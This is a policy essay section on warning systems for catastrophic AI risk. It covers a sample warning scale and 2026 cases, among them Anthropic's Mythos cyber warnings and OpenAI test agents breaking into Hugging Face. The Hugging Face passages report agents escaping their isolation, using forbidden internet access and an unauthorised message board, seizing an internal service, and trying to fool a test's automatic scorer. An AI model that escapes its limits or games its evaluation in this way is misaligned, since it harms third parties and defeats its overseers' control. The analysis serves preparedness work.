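In a 2009 study of US tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. In experiments published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people trusted and followed forecasts less when there were more false alarms, though moderate differences had little effect, and that people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. These results suggest that an AI warning system can still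 work despite some false alarms, especially if its warnings include probabilities.

Suppose 80% of hospitals act on the first warning, and a tenth of those still responding stop after each false alarm. After five false alarms, 47% of hospitals would still respond, and after ten, 28% would.

The cost of a warning should include this loss. The first false alarm reduces the response to the next warning by 8 percentage points. If that next warning has a 5% chance of being real, and a full response to it would save $10 billion, the lost response costs 0.08 × 0.05 × $10 billion = $40 million on average. Adding that to the $50 million cost of the precaution raises the threshold for warning from 0.5% to about 0.9%. Fatigue is therefore a reason to issue fewer warnings, but not to wait until an attack is nearly certain.

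Warnings at the lowest level should go to few people and require little action from them. Whoever issues a warning should later explain what happened after it. If a maintainer patched the software flaw in time, the lack of an attack may mean the warning worked.

Public debate about AI already has a cycle of alarm and dismissal. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal, describes frightening reports about AI agents followed quickly by "debunkings" that blame poor programming or bad security. The two sceptics doubt that the agents in the Hugging Face breach acted of their own volition, but they agree that such tools can do terrible damage. This dispute would not have undermined a warning limited to what the agents did. The Dutch experience in 1940 is a reason to keep the date separate from the warning as well.

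### A sample scale

The following scale is an illustration that no government or company uses. It covers catastrophic risks as the state laws define them, with cut-offs of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center used the same cut-offs to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Each warning concerns a named target, such as one maker's remote-access software, and gets three separate scores.

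| Score | Capability | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below the alert threshold | Nobody is known to want this harm | Attackers are more than a year from having the ability |
| 1 | Above the alert threshold, or the developer can't rule out the danger | Groups of this kind exist and look for such means | Three to twelve months |
| 2 | A working result, with grade A or B evidence | A particular group or AI agent is preparing or attempting it | Under three months, or attackers already have it |

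The scores then determine the level.

| Level | Scores required | Who declares it | Actions | Expires after | Step down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Capability 1 | The developer, or an evaluator working inside it | Tell the coordinator within 72 hours, test more often, list the products at risk | 90 days | A second team with strong elicitation finds the model below the alert threshold |
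| 2. Prepare | Capability 2, or capability 1 with intent or timing at 2 | The coordinator | Start patching and other lasting measures, and stop the model from moving into wider use | 60 days | Outside testers confirm that the attack no longer works, or disprove the original result |
| 3. Protect | Capability 2 and timing 2 | The coordinator and the agency responsible for the sector | Staff around the clock, disconnect exposed systems | 14 days | The most important systems are patched, and a week passes without new signs |
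| 4. Emergency | 2 for all three | The head of the agency | Give the public instructions, use emergency powers | 7 days | The attack has stopped, and 72 hours pass without new signs |

Suppose a model produces working attacks on a program that hospitals use, and a government institute reproduces the result. The capability score is 2. Criminals already attack hospitals, so the intent score is 1. The timing score depends on who might get such a model. In May 2026, *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put China's AI roughly seven to eight months behind America's. If nobody else is closer, the timing score is 1 and the warning level is Prepare.

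If thieves copy the model, timing goes to 2 and the level to Protect the same day, before anyone has been hurt. The level would rise to Emergency if a gang began using the model against hospitals. Theft is a real possibility. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that the two companies are at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. RAND designed the top two levels to protect against attacks by the most capable states.

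Adding the three scores would be simpler but misleading, because a demonstrated capability with no known attacker and a distant date would score 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, the same as a hostile group whose model can't do anything dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum faced a similar choice in its draft scale for jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood. The forum combines them, but the gain in capability limits how high or low the final rating can go. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the forum advises against relying on it before then.

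Officials can lower a volcano's warning level when the unrest beneath it fades, but a model that can write an attack will still be able to next month. The danger from a model falls mainly because defenders make progress, so the scale measures capability against a named target, and the score falls once a patch for that target works.

A warning with an expiry date needs a default for when officials do nothing. A bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler gives the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency misses the deadline, the developer may deploy the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That protects companies from endless delay but allows a dangerous model to be deployed if the reviewers are overworked. In the sample scale, an expired warning drops by one level unless the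 coordinator renews it and gives reasons. This prevents a warning from staying at orange indefinitely, but doesn't cancel a serious one all at once.

Developers could fit the scale to procedures they already have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before external release. At level 2, the developer would not move the model to the next stage. OpenAI says it has already held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

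Emergency powers would need new laws in most places. A report for California's governor in November proposed letting officials halt a model at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order once the imminent danger passes, and investigate afterwards. Developers could challenge the order in court. These are sensible limits for level 4, though California's legislature has not adopted them.

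The scale should be public even when a particular warning is secret, because a hospital can't prepare for a level it has never seen. The White House does not plan to publish its cyber framework for new models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends this, arguing that the framework mainly gives the government a head start, which could be valuable for its own cyber operations. That may justify keeping test results secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold what a hospital should do at each level.

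### Preparing responses instead of predicting dangers

Every warning scale depends on someone seeing the danger coming. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should rely less on such foresight. Experts disagree enormously about when AI will reach various milestones, and even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as described. For instance, pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to work out what they must be able to do across many possible crises, such as shutting down a model running on rented computers.

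Their method has three steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios in four classes: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power. Planners choose them to cover every combination of a few features, such as whether the harm is intended, and ignore how likely each is.
2. Rate each government ability against each scenario. Does it apply, could officials use it in time, and is there a substitute? Then score how well it works and how much harm it does to others.
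3. Choose a rule, such as "useful in most scenarios and never very harmful", and fund the abilities that satisfy it.

In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But when the team counted an ability only where it decided the outcome, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 abilities rated, with no substitutes. If each were ready 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

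The pilot provides little evidence for any particular ranking. The team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and calls the results tentative. The case for the approach is stronger, because the US government's response to Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what happens without such preparation. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise and fell back on export controls, a legally questionable power not designed for frontier AI. A warning a month earlier would have helped less than it should have, because officials had no suitable law to use.

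Mengesha and colleagues may overstate how little anyone can predict. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the Belfer Center study, told the Harvard Gazette that the likely kinds of catastrophe are fairly easy to foresee. He expects a large AI-enabled attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. The date is harder to predict, as one would also expect from military history.

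Response capacity and warning also substitute for each other. If better preparation cuts patching from twelve weeks to six, defenders gain as much margin as they would from six more weeks of notice, and the gain applies to every future flaw, though they still need a warning to know when to start. A government with little money should probably pay first for response measures that help in many scenarios, and use forecasts to decide when to activate the expensive ones.

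### Acting before AI research is automated

Some responses may stop being possible if governments wait. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He rates four of the 15 as reversible, such as countries refusing inspections, and six as difficult to reverse, such as AI chips spreading to places nobody is tracking. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

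His argument rests on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors could find. Running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can't prove to a rival country that every copy is gone, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters of chips everywhere.

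Better training methods make even the first task harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate (100,000 / 3²) and about 28 at the fast rate (100,000 / 60²). Inspectors could still find 11,000 chips but could hardly find 28.

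Automated AI research would speed this up and remove another means of control. A government can restrict the work of a fairly small number of leading researchers and interview them to check that they comply. It could not control research this way if thousands of copies of a model were doing it. Barnett therefore argues that governments should also prevent models that can automate research, even if the models are harmless in themselves. He doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

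Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing office, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), he says he expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until there is enough security and governance to slow down later, when it matters most.

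Both arguments depend on forecasts that could be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute calls itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Barnett's analysis also assumes a plan to limit the computing used for training. A government that relied on liability or company reporting instead would lose less if chips spread.

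Under the cost-loss rule, a measure is justified if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the option of restraint disappears this year, a 20% chance that governments will later want it, and that it would then be worth $100 billion. Keeping it open for the year is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $100 billion = $1 billion. A chip register that preserves the option for $200 million would be justified, while a halt costing hundreds of billions would need much higher probabilities or a much larger loss. Even someone who doubts most of Barnett's forecasts therefore has good reason to support cheap, early measures, but the case for slowing down now depends on accepting forecasts close to Christiano's.

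Governments are moving slowly by either standard. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on AI safeguards at a summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive the same year.

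## How warnings worked in 2026

Two events in 2026 tested these methods. In the spring, Anthropic warned officials and companies about what its Mythos models could do to other people's software. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, after several warning signs had appeared inside OpenAI.

### Mythos, from first use to forced withdrawal

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, at least six weeks before the public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. By late March the company was privately telling senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The public heard of the danger at about the same time as the officials, but only because an unpublished draft of Anthropic's announcement had leaked to Fortune.

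On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave it to more than 40 organisations to find flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* names 11 of them, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months.

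Anthropic also briefed CISA, the US cyber defence agency, but did not give it the model at first. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the National Security Agency was using the model and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it. Neither has CISA's job of helping banks and power plants protect themselves. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, though nobody has established that either caused the delay. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reports that CISA got full access only in early June. Even then, the White House had not told it how to use the model.

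*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, cites reports by 22 April that three people had gained access to Mythos without permission through a vendor's systems. Anthropic revoked their access and reported no other such problems. If the three had been attackers, the public would have had at most 15 days' notice from the announcement of Mythos.

A government order forced the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, but a defender who had already switched to Mythos 5 lost 18 days, about a fifth of a twelve-week patching programme. Officials had known about the Mythos models for around 11 weeks when they issued the order, but still had to resort to export controls.

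### How much notice each group had

The table calculates lead times using 1 September as the date the danger arrived, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from that month. It uses 28 March for "late March" and 8 June for CISA's access. The last two columns give the margin for the 12-week fix used in earlier examples and for a slower, 26-week fix.

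| Group | Start of notice | Lead time | Margin, 12-week fix | Margin, 26-week fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 February | 27 weeks | 15 weeks | 1 week |
| Senior US officials | Late March | 22 weeks | 10 weeks | −4 weeks |
| Chosen companies | 7 April | 21 weeks | 9 weeks | −5 weeks |
| Everyone else, from the official announcement | 7 April | 21 weeks | 9 weeks | −5 weeks |
| CISA, counting from its access to the model | Early June | 12 weeks | 0 weeks | −14 weeks |

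The chosen companies had the same figures as everyone else, but they were much better off because they could use the model to search for flaws. A hospital had to wait for its suppliers to find and patch flaws.

The slower fix is realistic for much critical infrastructure. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* quotes Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks, who said that patching the equipment that runs a cargo ship or a cell tower is harder than updating ordinary software. Cal-CSIC says that public bodies patch slowly because shutting down their systems can seriously affect the public. Its 28 April bulletin listed improvements to make within 30 to 90 days. An agency that started that day and took the full 90 days would have finished on 27 July, five weeks before September.

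Twelve weeks may be enough to fix one urgent flaw, but not the tens of thousands that Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find. To fix even 10,000 in the 21 weeks after the announcement, maintainers would have had to fix about 480 a week.

### The March warning and the autumn attacks

Anthropic's warning and the draft announcement combined several claims:

- **Capability.** Mythos was far ahead of other models at cyberattacks, could work with little supervision, and would soon have rivals that exploited flaws faster than defenders could respond.
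- **Intent.** The warning named no particular attacker. It assumed that criminals and hostile states would use such a model if they could get one.
- **Timing.** Large-scale attacks had become much more likely in 2026. A separate source told Axios that one could come that year.

The claim about Mythos itself held up well. After official tests, British ministers called the model "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier systems, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026). In July, three months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. At least one rival therefore had models with some of the same skills well before Graham's six months were up, though they were not necessarily as strong as Mythos.

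The autumn attacks are much weaker evidence for this claim. Many of them used Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and directs several agents at once. Its developer published it in July so that people could test their own networks. The NCSC said on 24 November that attackers were not exploiting new flaws. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that search for exposed systems and quickly try weak passwords. The attacks differed from earlier ones mostly in speed. The FBI found that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026).

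None of these reports shows attackers using a Mythos model. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the NCSC mentioned cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access. According to an FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), Chinese models were the most common on attackers' systems, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models.

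American models played a smaller part. The security company Check Point found them set up on three systems in a small sample of ten Artex systems whose operators had accidentally exposed their databases. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that one operator switched to Chinese models after running into the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that attackers also stole access keys to commercial models. Developers may therefore see such use under an innocent customer's name.

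The evidence on unsupervised work is mixed. In one campaign that Check Point studied, agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 goals without further instructions. They found serious flaws but stole nothing, and sometimes mistook a server's routine reply for a successful theft. In another, a China-linked group targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, but a person stayed in control, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. CrowdStrike, the security company that tracked the group, confirmed further activity inside nine of the organisations.

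The assumption about intent was correct but not very informative. Investigators linked the autumn campaigns to several China-linked groups, to extortion gangs and, in South Korea, probably to an individual in China who wanted money. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that US officials also suspect China-linked hackers of breaking into CIA and FBI systems, and that China denies it. A South Korean bank could not have learned from the March warning that it would be among the early targets.

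Japan's privacy regulator has published the best figures on timing. It received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com. Elbalad News' *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September (303 / 30) to about 52 in October (830 / 16), a fivefold increase. Some of the reports may be about the same attack, since a break-in at one cloud provider can affect many companies. The figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, though many are thought to have used it.

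Anthropic was therefore right that attacks would increase in 2026, but they increased partly for a different reason. "Much more likely" is also too vague to score, because it gives neither a probability nor a definition of a large-scale attack. In June, the NCSC made a more precise forecast that attackers would use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This described the method much better, but an organisation that took 2028 as the starting date would have been unprepared in September. On 3 November, two months into the rise, the NCSC's head repeated the 2028 date, as Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reported.

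The danger that Anthropic described may only now be arriving. In May, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that Chinese AI was seven to eight months behind. If that is still true, China would have a model as good as Mythos Preview in November or December, counting from the April announcement. Defenders who spent the whole period fixing flaws have had about 34 weeks, enough for even the 26-week fix. Those who thought the autumn attacks were all of the predicted danger might stop fixing flaws too soon.

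The release of Artex in July was a good indicator of the autumn attacks. A monitoring body watching for free tools of this kind would have had about five weeks before September, enough time to get weak passwords changed. Another sign followed in mid-August, when the South Korean banks' attacker left working files on the open internet. The files were there for about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). The FBI issued its alert on 13 November. Anthropic could have seen little of this in its own records, because the attackers mostly used other companies' models.

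### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff contained it and told the police. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not say whose it was. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight Chinese model instead and finished the analysis in hours. Defenders would do well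 to arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led it to investigate. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Hugging Face had no lead time because OpenAI did not know about the attack and so could not warn it.

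### Signs that came before the break-in

OpenAI had earlier signs that its agents were escaping their limits. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident | 46 |
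| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | Advised that the test did not have to stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 |

Stopping a test takes hours at most, so there was still time to prevent the break-in even after the last sign. Many defenders, by contrast, needed months to patch.

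The signs may look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts came to nothing. But a pause causes little disruption, so under the cost-loss rule even a small chance of a break-in would justify one.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running on these tests. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

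On 19 May METR also warned publicly that agents inside four companies, including OpenAI, could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The break-in 53 days later looked much like what METR had described, although staff had launched the agents. METR judged the agents' capabilities well, but OpenAI could not tell from the warning which test to stop.

### What METR's inquiry found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, to investigate. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. According to OpenAI, some agents refused to take part.

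The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, had said they were after the answers. METR's different explanation took five weeks to appear, but what the agents could do was clear from the break-in within days. Hugging Face would have needed the same defences whichever explanation was right.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read were from 7 July or later. They did not examine the agents' earlier behaviour in training or how OpenAI had responded to it. The inquiry is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but outsiders depend on OpenAI's own account for what the company knew in May. That account is more believable than most because OpenAI admits in it that it should have responded sooner.

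### Which link failed

In the Mythos case, the warning failed mainly because many organisations did not act on it. Anthropic noticed the danger, interpreted it correctly and told officials within about five weeks. On 15 April, 20 weeks before September, British ministers wrote to businesses urging them to fix outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. Attackers then got in largely through basic weaknesses that many organisations had not fixed. The warning also spread slowly in places, most obviously at CISA, but companies could have changed their passwords without access to Mythos or help from CISA.

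OpenAI staff noticed the agents' behaviour in May and June, and on 27 June they knew which test it came from, but they failed to recognise that the test was dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, and someone had graded the alert as severe, the test would have stopped two weeks before the break-in.
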